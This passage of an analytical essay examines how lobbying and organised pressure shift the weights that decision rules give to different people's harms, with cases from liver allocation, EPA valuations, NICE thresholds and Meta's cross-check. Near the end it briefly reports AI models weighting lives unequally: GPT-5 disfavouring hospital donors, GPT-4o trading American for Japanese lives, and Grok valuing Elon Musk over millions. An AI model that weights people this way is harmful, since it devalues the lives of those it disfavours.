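The weights in real trade policy may be much closer to equal. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, an article named after the original, fitted the model to American non-tariff trade barriers in 1983. They estimated that the government gave welfare a weight of about 0.98 and contributions about 0.02. In the formula above, that makes *a* about 49, so a person in an organised industry counted only about 1.02 times as much as anyone else. That would leave the blackout in Q, since moving it takes a multiplier above 1.2.

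Goldberg and Maggi called this result surprising, but it fits the modest trade barriers they observed, which had an average coverage of 13 percent. They could still reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare. Their figure describes one year of trade policy in manufacturing, and other decisions may be easier to influence. In Grossman and Helpman's model of elections, parties put more weight on welfare when more voters are well informed. Few voters are likely to know about a multiplier inside a utility's software, so *a* may be lower there than for trade.

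The same reasoning applies to a company that cares about both its revenue and its users' welfare. Paying customers take the place of the organised group, and *a* describes how much revenue the company would give up for its users. If the company cares only about revenue, *a* is zero and people who can't affect its revenue have no weight.

### Competition between pressure groups

The economist Gary Becker gave a more optimistic account in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983). He argued that groups which stand to lose from a policy will fight back, and will fight harder when the policy is wasteful. Suppose the city taxes P to subsidise Q. Of the first $100 it takes, $5 is lost because people change their behaviour to avoid the tax. Such losses typically grow faster than the tax, so taking $200 might waste $20. Q's residents gain $95 from the first $100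 but only $85 from the second, so they have less reason to push for the second. P's residents still stand to lose the full $100.

In the power-cut example, P's residents would lose 6,000 units from a change that saves Q's residents 5,000. If both districts organise equally well, P should win. Grossman and Helpman's model gives the same result. When everyone belongs to an organised group, everyone has a weight of 1 + *a*, so cutting off P scores 18,000, cutting off Q scores 15,000, and the government cuts off Q. Becker's argument is therefore a reason to let both sides lobby, and a reason not to assume that pressure always makes policy worse.

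Even then, P's residents may have to pay for a result that equal weights would give them for free. With *a* at 2, Q could offer up to 5,000, which is more than the 2,000 the government would lose by moving the blackout to P. P would have to offer 3,000 to match the difference. That is 3 units per resident, half of what each would lose in a blackout.

Competition also protects only the groups that can compete. Becker recognised that groups differ in how efficiently they produce pressure, partly because some control free riding better than others. If P's residents work long hours, distrust officials or never hear about the proposal, they won't lobby effectively, however wasteful it is. Becker's argument is about limiting waste and doesn't address who ought to have the money, so it doesn't rule out a transfer from the weak to the strong that wastes nothing.

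Lefebvre and Martimort observe that bargaining of the kind in Grossman and Helpman's model always has efficient outcomes, in which each group's offers truthfully reflect its preferences. But people outside the bargaining affect the result only as far as the decision-maker cares about them. Grossman and Helpman explain why organised groups may want the government to use tariffs even when direct payments would waste less. If the government could hand out cash easily, groups would have to bid more against one another, and the government would keep more of the gain.

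### Information and intensity

Lobbying can also improve a decision by telling officials things they didn't know. A hospital knows how long its generator lasts, and a tenants' association knows which lifts fail in a power cut. Grossman and Helpman accept that interest groups can educate voters and policymakers, but say listeners should be wary because the groups have a stake in the answer.

Suppose Q's association shows that 400 residents depend on breathing machines and would each lose 4 units in a blackout, not 1. That raises Q's total from 5,000 to 6,200, just above P's 6,000, and the blackout moves to P. This is legitimate because the association corrected *h*, the harm per person, and everyone's harm weight stayed at 1. Officials could have used the same facts if a single nurse had sent them in a letter, so they needed to hear the association but did not need to give its members extra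 weight.

The remaining problem is that officials hear more from some groups than from others. If breathing machines are equally common in P, 80 people there also need one. Adding the same 3 units for each brings P's total to 6,240, so the blackout should go back to Q. P's residents lost power in the meantime only because nobody had collected their figures. A city that accepts new information from one district should therefore collect the same information from the other.

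Some defenders see lobbying as evidence of how strongly people feel. Anyone can claim to care about a result, but someone who gives up a week's wages or stands in the rain with a placard probably does. Grossman and Helpman interpret protests such as those at the 1999 World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle partly as attempts to show politicians how strongly a group feels. Such evidence is valuable because ordinary votes and chatbot labels record little about the intensity of people's preferences.

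Spending is a poor measure of intensity, though, because, like willingness to pay, it depends on income. If Q's residents are richer and would pay 2 units of contributions to avoid 1 unit of harm, their weight in Grossman and Helpman's formula becomes 2 + *a*. If *a* is 2, they count twice as much as an unorganised group.

Time is more evenly spread than money, so the length of a queue at a public meeting may show intensity better than donations do. But the queue still leaves out people who work evenings, care for someone or can't leave home without a breathing machine. Even a perfect measure of intensity would belong in *h*, not in the harm weight.

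### A say in proportion to what is at stake

The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey make a stronger case for unequal influence in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). They argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, so equal votes are right only when everyone has about the same stake. It would be strange to give a whole country equal votes on whom one person should marry, and less extreme cases may differ only in degree.

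In the power-cut vote, each resident of P would have 6 votes and each resident of Q would have 1. P's residents would cast 6,000 votes for sparing P, and Q's would cast 5,000 for sparing Q. These match the harm totals when everyone's harm is weighted equally, so the city would cut off Q. When there are two options and everybody votes in their own interest, giving people votes in proportion to their stakes produces the smallest total harm. Giving people different numbers of votes can therefore be a way to weight their harms equally.

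This is a good argument for giving people who live beside a power line more say over it than people across the country, but it doesn't also justify giving more weight to harms they suffer. If the city measured 6 units of harm for each resident of P and then multiplied by 6 because of their high stakes, P's total would be 36,000, and the system would protect P even if a blackout would do six times more harm in Q.

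Actual lobbying matches the proportional ideal only by chance, because the pressure a group exerts depends on its money and how well it organises as well as on what it has at stake. A mining company may lose more money from a water rule than the families downstream, but profit and children's health aren't stakes of the same kind. To apply the principle, somebody would have to measure stakes independently of the campaign, and the people who know them best would again have a reason to exaggerate.

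*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength, and it recommends adding some randomness to algorithmic decisions. One version would give P a 6,000 in 11,000 chance of being spared, or about 55 percent. Expected harm would be about 5,455 units, more than the 5,000 from always cutting off Q, but Q would sometimes be spared despite its weaker claim. A lottery like this may suit repeated blackouts better than a single emergency. In either case the chances depend on harm, so a district couldn't improve them by hiring a lobbyist.

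### The authority of elected governments

Someone might accept all these objections and still think that an elected government may choose unequal weights. Reasonable people disagree about how much priority to give the worse off or how far to protect small towns. Elections at least give each voter an equal vote and a chance to remove whoever chose badly. If a council debates openly and decides to favour rural clinics, an engineer who quietly resets the weights to 1 overrules the residents and puts experts in charge, which has its own problems.

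This argument seems right about who should decide, but it doesn't show that every decision is justified. P's residents can accept the council's authority and still argue that the council gave them too little weight. The argument also assumes that people have a roughly equal say in what governments do. If organised or wealthy groups have far more influence than other voters, they can't defend what they got by appealing to the electorate's authority.

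The best-known attempt to measure that influence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they supported a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated the views of people at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change. Then they checked whether the government had made the change within four years. The table shows how strongly each group's support predicted adoption, on a scale where zero means no relationship.

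| Whose support | Considered alone | Considered with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| People with middle incomes | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| People at the 90th percentile | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

On their own, the views of people with middle incomes predicted policy quite well, but that relationship almost disappeared once Gilens and Page accounted for affluent people and interest groups. The government adopted about 18 percent of the changes that a fifth of affluent people supported, and about 45 percent of those that four-fifths supported. Business groups appeared to have nearly twice as much influence as mass-membership groups.

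Critics soon questioned whether the data could support such a stark contrast. The two income groups held very similar views (a correlation of 0.78), which makes it hard to tell whose views mattered. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used simulated data to show that the method could underestimate the influence of ordinary citizens. He also noted that the three predictors together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

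*When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, counted how often each income group got the policies it wanted. Majorities of middle-income and high-income people agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the rich got what they wanted 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Policies that only low-income people supported passed about 19 percent of the time, roughly half the rate for policies that only the middle or only the rich supported.

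The political scientist Peter Enns made a similar argument, having found that policy would look much the same whichever income group the government followed. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015) that it still matters whether ordinary people get a policy because they want it or because richer people happen to want it too. The distinction is important to P's residents, who would be safe only until their interests diverged from Q's. But few of the questions in the data involved a sharp divergence, so the data can't show very precisely who wins when one occurs.

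Researchers have since found that policy also follows the views of the better off more closely in Germany and the Netherlands, where private campaign money plays a smaller part. Contributions therefore can't be the whole explanation. Officials may also share the outlook of the people they went to school with. Elkjær and Klitgaard reviewed 25 such studies in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2021) and found that the results depended heavily on the statistical model. Studies that included the income groups' views in the same model tended to find much more inequality than studies that considered each group separately.

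On balance, the evidence suggests that policy tends to favour affluent people and organised interests, but not that everyone else has no influence. It doesn't show how large any harm weight is, because the surveys recorded which policies people wanted, not how much they stood to lose. But it is strong enough that an official can't defend a weight just by pointing out that an elected government approved it.

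### Fair processes and control over AI

Similar questions arise when a company decides how its AI system should behave. Developers often say that a system should follow its users' intentions or be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that neither aim gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties whose interests conflict. An assistant that drafts a letter for a landlord can be helpful to the landlord and harmful to the tenant. They also think both aims have the wrong kind of justification, because neither adequately addresses the need to justify the system to the people it affects, who may hold very different values.

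They propose that AI systems should follow principles produced by a fair process. These principles determine how far each person's claims on the system extend. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) develops a similar view, in which a good assistant responds to the needs of its users and society by following principles that people have actively endorsed. The right principles may vary between practices and places, so a triage program and a tutoring program need not follow the same ones.

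Rawls's veil of ignorance is one way to make such a process fair. In experiments reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group gather resources. Those who didn't know their position in the group were more likely to choose a principle that favoured the worst-off member. People who know they live in Q can't choose without knowing their position, but they can at least discuss a general principle. The public can also examine a principle more easily than thousands of separate judgements in a training set.

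Much of the difficulty with Gabriel and Keeling's proposal is deciding what counts as "fair". If a company invites comments on its principles and Q's association sends 200 trained speakers, the process may be open to everyone and still give Q most of the say. A developer might try to protect P by having a language model work out what P's residents would object to. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) calls this a "soft" version of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's demand that people justify norms through actual discussion with those affected. It also cites evidence that language models' simulations still fall short on contested ethical questions. Simulating P's residents may help engineers notice an objection, but it isn't a substitute for the residents' consent.

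The economist Maximilian Kasy is more concerned with who controls the process. In an earlier article with Abebe, he treated the weights implied by decisions as a measure of power. *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) starts from the premise that an AI system maximises one measurable objective in a society where people want different things. Every such system therefore creates winners and losers, and whoever controls the objective controls the trade-off between them. Controlling the objective requires data and computing power, which Kasy calls the "means of prediction".

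Kasy doubts that companies will give up this control for ethical reasons. If they mainly maximise profit, they will adopt ethical policies only when these are cheap or protect them from lawsuits, boycotts and regulation. He therefore wants the people affected to have democratic control over the objectives, at several levels of society as well as through national elections. He thinks giving each person property rights over their own data wouldn't be enough.

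His argument complicates any simple case against organised pressure, because he hopes that pressure such as strikes, boycotts, journalism and litigation will change how companies behave. P's residents may need a tenants' union and a good lawyer just to get the weight they should have had from the start. Banning pressure would hurt them more than Q's residents, who may already know the engineers socially. So a weight isn't wrong just because a group campaigned for it.

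### Taking the power away

A better way to judge a change is to ask whether the stated reason would still support it if the group pressing for it had the same needs but no money, lobbyists, famous friends or votes that a politician wants. If the reason still holds, the group's power may have brought it to officials' attention but isn't part of the justification.

Q's breathing machines pass this test, because 400 people would need them even if the association shut down. Early vaccines for meat-plant workers pass too, since infections spread through the plants whether or not the industry lobbied governors. The rich Seattle donor's offer to pay for ten dialysis patients in return for one place fails, because without the money there would be no reason to accept it. A multiplier of 1.5 for being well organised fails most clearly.

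The test fits Gabriel's earlier argument that private goals can't justify the use of AI in certain public settings, and that developers have a duty to test their systems and explain the results in plain language. An official has to state a reason before anyone can apply the test to it. "Stakeholder feedback" is too vague because it leaves out what the stakeholders told the official.

The test applies to the reasons offered for a proposal, not to the votes that settle whether it wins. If taking away a group's power meant ignoring every vote its members cast, no democratic decision could pass the test. If a council votes to protect the district with the only hospital, the hospital is the reason, and it would be just as good a reason in a district with few voters.

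Threats are harder to judge. Suppose Q's residents say they will block the roads if they lose power, which could delay an ambulance. That harm is real, and a city might have to give way to prevent it. But the reason fails the test because it exists only as long as Q can carry out the threat. Officials should record the decision as a concession and shouldn't put a permanent multiplier in the software, because it would keep favouring Q after the threat had passed.

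A group shouldn't count for less because it is powerful, either. GPT-5 chose hospital donors less often than other patients with the same needs, but donating is no better a reason to turn patients away than to move them to the front.

Officials can still use a respectable reason to hide a favour. One check is whether a weaker group with the same facts got the same treatment. If the city added 3 units for each breathing machine in Q but ignored the machines in P, it wasn't acting on the reason it gave. Another check is whether the change is no larger than the reason supports. The machines in Q add 1,200 units to the district's total, whereas a multiplier of 1.5 adds 2,500, so at least 1,300 of those units need another explanation.

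## Cases in which organised groups changed the weights

Most documented campaigns to change harm weights have targeted formulas that officials apply and that long predate AI systems. These formulas help decide who gets a donated liver and how much cleaner air is worth in the United States, and which medicines England's health service buys. Two newer cases, Meta's moderation of posts and the US government's purchases of chatbots, involve machine learning.

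### Who gets a donated liver

When a liver becomes available in the United States, software ranks the patients on a national waiting list, and hospitals receive offers in that order. The software applies written rules and doesn't learn from data. For most patients, it measures illness by the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which runs from 6 (least ill) to 40 (most ill). The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network sets the rules. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a nonprofit, ran the network for about four decades under a government contract.

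Until 2020, the rules for allocating donated livers often gave more priority to where patients were than to how sick they were. The country was divided into 58 donation service areas within 11 regions, according to Maryland Today's *Study Suggests Fixes for Persistent Geographic Inequity in Liver Transplants*. A liver generally went to the sickest suitable patient in the donor's own area, then in the region, then elsewhere. Patients all over New Jersey could therefore get a liver from Newark before a sicker patient across the river in New York City. Money could help patients get around the boundaries. Associated Press' *Some Hospitals Wary of New Liver Transplant Rules* reported that wealthier patients sometimes travelled to other states.

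Hospitals in places with long waiting lists wanted the boundaries removed. The news site The Markup, which investigated the dispute together with the Washington Post, traced much of the campaign to the Coalition for Organ Distribution Equity. A New York hospital association and the organisations that collect organs in New York City and Los Angeles founded this lobbying group in 2015. By September 2017 it had more than a dozen members, mostly hospitals, in New York, California and Massachusetts.

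That December, after five years of argument, the network's board approved a compromise. It kept the areas and regions but added a circle of 150 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. According to UNOS's *Policy development* (2023), the most urgent patients in the circle, including those with MELD scores of at least 32, would have had early access to the liver even if a boundary separated them from the donor. The compromise would have dealt with the problem at the Hudson River, but it never took effect.

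The coalition kept pressing against the compromise. In May 2018 the lawyer Motty Shulman asked the Department of Health and Human Services to set it aside, and in July he sued on behalf of six patients. The New York hospital association paid for at least part of the lawsuit and, according to tax records, paid his firm about $200,000. Three of the patients told The Markup that coalition hospitals had recruited them. A New York congressman also introduced a bill for wider sharing, and all but one of its 27 co-sponsors came from the three states. The association gave $57,200 to the campaigns of six New York legislators who sponsored the bill.

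Two weeks after the lawsuit began, the department told the network that it "has not justified and cannot justify" the old boundaries and gave it until December to replace them. In *Callahan et al v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2020), a later case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, the judge described the rush that followed. The network's liver committee voted less than 24 hours after public comments closed. Its members had received 1,200 comments in a nearly unreadable spreadsheet, and 17 comments from major institutions never reached them.

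The committee recommended a plan that gave more priority to patients near the donor. The board instead chose acuity circles, a plan that gave more priority to very ill patients farther away. NEDS, the organisation that collects organs in much of New England, reports that the vote was 30 to 7.

### What the new rule changed

The new rule took effect in February 2020. In outline, software offers a liver to patients in this order:

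1. Patients in the most urgent category, such as those with sudden liver failure, within 500 nautical miles of the donor's hospital.
2. Patients with MELD scores of at least 37, first within 150 nautical miles, then 250, then 500.
3. Patients with scores from 33 to 36, in the same three steps.
4. Patients with lower scores, in further bands down to 15.

News reports often give the first sharing distance as 575 miles (500 nautical miles), but the search starts at that distance only for the most urgent category. For someone with long-term liver disease and a score of 37, it starts at about 173 miles (150 nautical miles).

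*Policy impact*, a set of replies that UNOS published in 2023, reproduces The Markup's figures for adult transplants in 2019 and 2021:

| State | Change in transplants | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| New York | +146 | about +32% |
| California | +56 | +6% |
| Alabama | −56 | −44% |
| Louisiana | −65 | −27% |
| South Dakota | −6 | −50% |

Transplants in Kansas fell by 37.5 percent, according to KCUR (2023). The Markup's *Poorer States Suffer Under New Organ Donation Rules* (2023) found that the states that lost transplants were mostly poorer and had higher death rates from liver disease.

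Defenders of the rule reply that a state's number of transplants is the wrong measure. UNOS's *Policy impact* (2023) reports that transplants rose by more than 4 percent nationally in the first two years, while fewer patients left the waiting list because they had died or become too sick for surgery. Such removals rose by more than 10 percent in Mississippi and Kansas but held steady or fell in Alabama, Louisiana, Iowa and South Dakota. This reply is strong because the purpose of a transplant is to prevent a death. Some of the transplants Alabama lost may have gone to sicker people elsewhere, while less urgent patients in Alabama waited longer.

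UNOS's statistical argument is weaker. It found no significant difference between the states' transplant numbers before and after the change, and inferred that the shifts had no known connection to the rule. But its test compared the whole set of state totals in the two periods. If one state fell from 100 transplants to 50 and another rose from 50 to 100, the set would be unchanged and the test would show no difference. UNOS is more convincing when it notes that the pandemic began weeks after the rule did and disrupted hospitals at different times, so the rule may not explain all of Alabama's loss.

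In *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* (2025), Tanaka, Wehby and colleagues compared outcomes for the sickest patients before and after the change. Under the old rule, about 21 or 22 percent of patients who joined the list with scores of at least 37 died or became too sick for a transplant within 30 days, wherever they were listed. Under the new rule, this fell to 16.5 percent at hospitals with the fewest people living nearby and 12.1 percent at those in the middle third. Patients in thinly populated areas therefore did better than before, but now fared worse than patients elsewhere. After adjusting for other differences, Tanaka and colleagues estimated that the odds of death or dropout were 1.7 times as high at hospitals with the fewest people nearby as at those in the middle group.

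The circles probably explain part of this gap, because using the same distance everywhere can favour places with more people. A circle of 150 nautical miles around Philadelphia takes in much of the mid-Atlantic coast, while one around Salt Lake City is mostly empty land with few potential donors. Tanaka and colleagues found no such gap for patients with sudden liver failure, for whom the donor search starts at 500 nautical miles.

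### Patients who never reach the list

The rule considers only people whom a hospital has put on the waiting list. Suppose two states each have 100 residents who need a liver. Hospitals list 50 of them in one state and 25 in the other, all equally ill. If the states share 30 livers among the listed patients, the first state gets 20 and the second gets 10. Each listed patient has the same chance of getting a liver, but a resident who needs one is half as likely to get it in the second state as in the first, even if nobody gives the second state's residents a lower weight.

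Access to the list does vary in this way. *Insurance, Region, and Ethnicity Drive Gaps in Liver Transplant Access* (McNulty, 2026) reports that patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, made up 24.7 percent of liver listings in states that had expanded the programme and 10.6 percent in states that hadn't. At two large centres in Texas the figure was 0.2 percent. The Northeast had 2.6 times as many registrations per death from alcohol-related liver disease as the West.

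UNOS replies that federal law requires it to allocate livers to listed patients and that it doesn't control which patients hospitals accept. So a better sharing rule can't solve the whole problem, but this doesn't show that the present rule treats everyone with liver failure equally.

Another complaint about New York is that it imported livers while failing to collect some of its own. An audit completed in 2019 found that the city's organ-collection organisation had often missed chances to obtain donations. But the patients waiting in New York hospitals hadn't caused these failures, and penalising them would be like giving every household in a district less weight because some had refused a free battery.

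### The counter-suit and the present position

In April 2019, fourteen transplant centres, mostly in the South and Midwest, and four patients sued to stop the new rule. Vanderbilt University's medical centre said that under the rule it would perform 220 fewer transplants over five years and lose nearly $200 million. In January 2020, Judge Amy Totenberg refused to block the rule. She wrote that her task was to decide whether the policymakers had met minimum legal standards, not which policy was best.

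Internal emails became public as the lawsuit continued. The Markup's *In Emails, Contractor Tries To Orchestrate New Federal Transplant Policy* describes messages that Alexandra Glazier, who runs NEDS, sent when she was on the network's board. In November 2017 she urged a government lawyer to have the health secretary order wider sharing of lungs, partly because this would send a signal about livers. Glazier responds that board members are supposed to give their opinions, that the plaintiffs sought only her emails, and that she had nothing to do with the New York lawsuits.

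UNOS denies that the liver lawsuit was the driving force, and the aim of wider sharing did predate the coalition. A federal regulation of 2000 required the network to share organs as widely as feasible, and the network's own board called the geographic gaps unacceptable in 2012. But Glazier herself cites a report by Congress's audit office that attributed the 2020 rule to a government directive issued after a critical comment. Shulman, the coalition's lawyer, wrote that comment and so helped bring about the directive, which ended the compromise.

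The lawsuit was still unresolved in early 2024, and the circles remain in use. *Current policy & guidance*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees transplants, lists them as the liver policy. The network had planned to replace them with continuous distribution, a system without fixed circles, but in July 2025 the agency told it to pause that work (OPTN, 2025). In January 2026 the network's executive committee sent a project called "Optimizing Liver Allocation" for development, but the vote approved no policy change (OPTN, 2026). The ideas the liver committee had grouped under that theme concerned matters such as priority for liver-cancer patients, not the circles.

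The main reason for sharing livers more widely is that a dying patient's claim to one shouldn't depend on which side of a river the hospital is on. That reason would hold even if the New York hospitals had no money, lawyers or friends in Congress. The worry about rural patients is also a good reason regardless of anyone's influence, but Vanderbilt's lost revenue is not. Officials who took both reasons seriously would share livers widely and also correct for sparse populations and poor access to the waiting list. Researchers at Maryland and Carnegie Mellon have proposed letting the sharing distance vary with local disease and the local supply of organs. They found that the current circles had not significantly reduced geographic inequality and had led to the loss of more usable livers.

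### Older people and air pollution

Pressure can also restore equal weights, as it did when older Americans objected to a formula at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency's analysis of the Bush administration's Clear Skies plan to cut power plant pollution included an alternative estimate that set the value of a statistical life at $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million for people over 70. The reduction of about 37 percent came from an old British survey of what people would pay for safety.

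The choice mattered because air pollution kills mostly older people. If 800 of 1,000 people saved were over 70, the lower value would reduce the total benefit from $3.7 billion to $2.58 billion, so a $3 billion rule would no longer appear worthwhile.

Groups representing older people joined environmental campaigners in attacking what they called the "senior death discount". Older people also complained about it at the Environmental Protection Agency's public meetings on ageing and the environment. In May 2003 the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, said the agency would not use the discount in its decisions, and the White House budget office told other agencies to stop using it.

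The older people argued that a person's death does not matter less because the person is old. That argument did not depend on their votes or their powerful lobby. An economist could answer that someone of 75 usually loses fewer years of life than someone of 40, so the discount corrected the measured harm without changing the harm weight. That would be a better defence if the agency had calculated the discount from years lost. If the older person had 10 years left and the younger one 40, the agency's figures came to $230,000 a year for the older person and $92,500 for the younger. The agency therefore valued neither deaths nor years of life equally, and the evidence that older people would pay 37 percent less for safety was thin.

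In January 2026 the EPA went much further, in a rule on pollution from gas turbines. It stopped putting a dollar value on the health gains from reducing fine particles and ozone, but still counted companies' costs. Suppose a rule costs companies $100 million and prevents 30 deaths. If each prevented death is valued at $10 million, the rule has a net benefit of $200 million. Without that value, it shows a net loss of $100 million, because the prevented deaths have no weight in the total.

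The agency said its earlier estimates had implied more certainty than the science allowed, and that it still considered health effects. Industry groups had argued for years that counting the gains from cutting fine particles made rules aimed at other pollutants look better than they were. That doesn't prove their lobbying produced the decision, which also suited an administration that wanted fewer regulations.

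Anyone could give uncertainty as a reason, so it passes the power-removed test. But the decision does badly on the two further checks. The agency went on pricing companies' costs, which are uncertain too. And uncertainty would normally justify a range of values, but leaving out the price has the same effect on the total as setting it to zero. In 2024 the agency had estimated that a stricter limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032. Doubt about whether the true number was 2,000 or 4,500 would justify entering that range, but not entering zero.

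### The price of a healthy year in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's National Health Service on which medicines to buy. Its committees compare a medicine's extra cost with the extra years of healthy life it brings, counting a year in poor health as a fraction of a healthy one. For about two decades, NICE normally approved medicines that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per extra healthy year. From April 2026 the range is £25,000 to £35,000.

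The increase was part of a trade agreement that Britain and the United States announced in December 2025. The US government had threatened tariffs on imported medicines and complained that other rich countries paid too little for them. Drug companies had also been pressing Britain to pay more, and Merck had cancelled a £1 billion research centre in London that September. Under the agreement, Britain would spend more on new medicines and the United States would exempt British medicines from the new tariffs.

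A higher threshold helps patients whose medicines were slightly too expensive under the old one, and NICE expected to approve three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. It also helps companies, because a firm that would have priced a treatment at £30,000 per healthy year can now price the same treatment at £35,000.

The people who lose are harder to identify. If the health service pays for a medicine from a fixed budget, it has less for nurses, operations and older treatments. Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the service gained an extra healthy year for about every £13,000 it spent, and the government has used about £15,000 in its analyses. At £15,000, a medicine that costs £35,000 per healthy year displaces about 2.3 healthy years for every one it provides. Approving it therefore implicitly gives the patients who receive it about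 2.3 times the weight of the patients who lose other care. At the old upper limit of £30,000, the implied weight was already 2.

On these figures, every £1 billion spent on medicines at the new upper limit would gain about 29,000 healthy years, compared with about 67,000 if it were spent elsewhere in the service. In *The Lancet*, Huseyin Naci and colleagues similarly estimated that the new medicines NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 brought patients 3.75 million healthy years at a cost of £75 billion, and that other health services could have produced about 5 million with the same money.

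The industry replied that NICE had not raised its threshold in more than twenty years, so inflation had made it much stricter. It also argued that low prices delay patients' access to new treatments and drive research and clinical trials abroad. Critics of the increase answer that the threshold should follow what it costs the health service to produce a healthy year, which need not rise with other prices. Economists at the Office of Health Economics, a research body that the drug industry's trade association founded, have questioned how reliable the York estimate of that cost is. The estimate rests on difficult inferences about how spending affects deaths. But the true cost would have to be more than twice the estimate before a medicine at £35,000 per healthy year produced as much health as it displaced. The health losses would also be smaller if the government increased the health budget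 to pay for the medicines, although taxpayers or other public services would then bear the cost.

The argument about inflation passes the power-removed test, because its merits would be the same if drug companies had no factories to move. The tariff threat fails because, although avoiding tariffs protects jobs and so benefits other people, that benefit depended on a higher threshold only because the American government made it a condition. The rich donor in Seattle set a similar condition by offering to pay for ten patients' dialysis in return for one place. A British minister might reasonably give way to such a threat, but should then describe the higher threshold as a concession made for a trade deal and estimate how much health British patients will lose as a result.

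### Prominent accounts at Meta

Meta uses machine-learning models to flag and remove many of the posts that break its rules on Facebook and Instagram. The models make mistakes, and mistakes about famous people embarrass the company, so Meta created a programme called cross-check. Under cross-check, a flagged post from an account on a special list usually stayed up until extra reviewers had looked at it.

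Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its decisions, published its findings on the cross-check programme in December 2022. The extra review took more than five days on average. The board concluded that Meta had designed cross-check mainly to serve its business interests, although the company had presented it as a way to protect expression and human rights.

When a model flags a post, a wrong decision can harm the person who wrote it, if the post is removed, or the people it threatens or humiliates, if it stays up. Cross-check gave more weight to the harm to the writer when the writer was prominent. If Meta removed an ordinary user's abusive post after an hour and a listed user's after five days, the second post would be visible 120 times as long, and probably to a much larger audience.

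The people on the list didn't need to lobby, because many of them brought in advertising or could complain in public, and Meta anticipated the trouble they could cause. In Grossman and Helpman's model, a government weighs contributions against general welfare. Similar reasoning fits a company that weighs revenue against its users' welfare, with valuable accounts in place of the organised group.

Some of the reasons for extra review pass the power-removed test, though the revenue an account brings in does not. If Meta wrongly removes a journalist's report on a massacre, many readers lose information they may not get elsewhere, and that would be true even if the journalist had few followers and no lawyer. The board accepted this reasoning and recommended that Meta put such accounts ahead of business partners. It also wanted Meta to hide seriously harmful posts while reviewers checked them.

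Meta kept the programme but changed it, agreeing in March 2023 to adopt 26 of the board's 32 recommendations in full or in part. It refused to mark the protected accounts publicly, arguing that this could make them targets. Meta also uses software that can select any user's post for extra review, taking into account the post's likely reach and the chance of a mistake. In January 2025 Meta said it would require a higher degree of confidence before its automated systems removed posts. That gives ordinary users some of the protection from wrongful removal that prominent users already had, but it also leaves up more posts that harm the people they target.

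### Federal purchasing and neutral chatbots

The US government has used its power as a customer to influence how language models behave. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that requires the models federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

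One of the order's examples describes a model that said a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Taken literally, that answer gives one person's hurt more weight than billions of deaths, and a utilitarian of any political party would object to it. But the order sets no harm weights and does not require developers to measure them.

That December, the budget office instructed agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models. A developer that breaks the principles can lose its contract and, under the order, may also have to pay for shutting the model down. Developers can show that they comply by disclosing documents such as their instructions to the model and their test results, without handing over the model itself.

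Two large developers published tests of political bias in the months after the order. In October 2025 OpenAI reported results on about 500 questions covering 100 topics, and said GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less bias than OpenAI's earlier models. In November Anthropic described a test with 1,350 pairs of requests for the same kind of help, written from opposite political sides. Anthropic rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 as even-handed in 95 percent of pairs and GPT-5 in 89 percent. Given the timing, the order may have encouraged this work, but both companies had studied political bias before it and had reason to keep users of every political view.

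These tests measure whether a model argues equally well for both sides, not whether it counts everyone's harm equally. A model could write equally good essays for and against immigration and still trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, as GPT-4o did in the study by Mazeika and colleagues. An agency that wanted to know how a model would rank disaster victims would have to test that separately.

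A demand for neutrality passes the power-removed test, since people of any party have reason not to want a public agency's software to take sides against them. It is less clear whether officials will apply the demand evenly, because the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideology, and the government that judges whether a model is neutral has political interests of its own. Even-handed officials would object just as strongly to a model that favoured the government's allies. One way to check is to look at how officials respond to Grok, which federal agencies could buy from September 2025 and which three months later chose Elon Musk's brain over the lives of 16 million people.

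## Ways to insulate the weights, and what they cost

Insulation prevents a group's size, money or power from changing the harm weights in the first place, whereas officials and companies usually have to defend a favour only after they have granted it. A traditional method is to let an independent body set the weights, but such bodies can still face outside pressure. NICE raised its threshold under a trade deal, and critics think hospital lobbyists captured the transplant network. Designers of AI systems can also restrict which factors a system uses or how it receives people's preferences.

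### Barring personal characteristics

In *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a commission appointed by Germany's transport minister set out 20 rules for self-driving cars. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The same rule bars people who create a traffic risk from sacrificing people who had no part in it.

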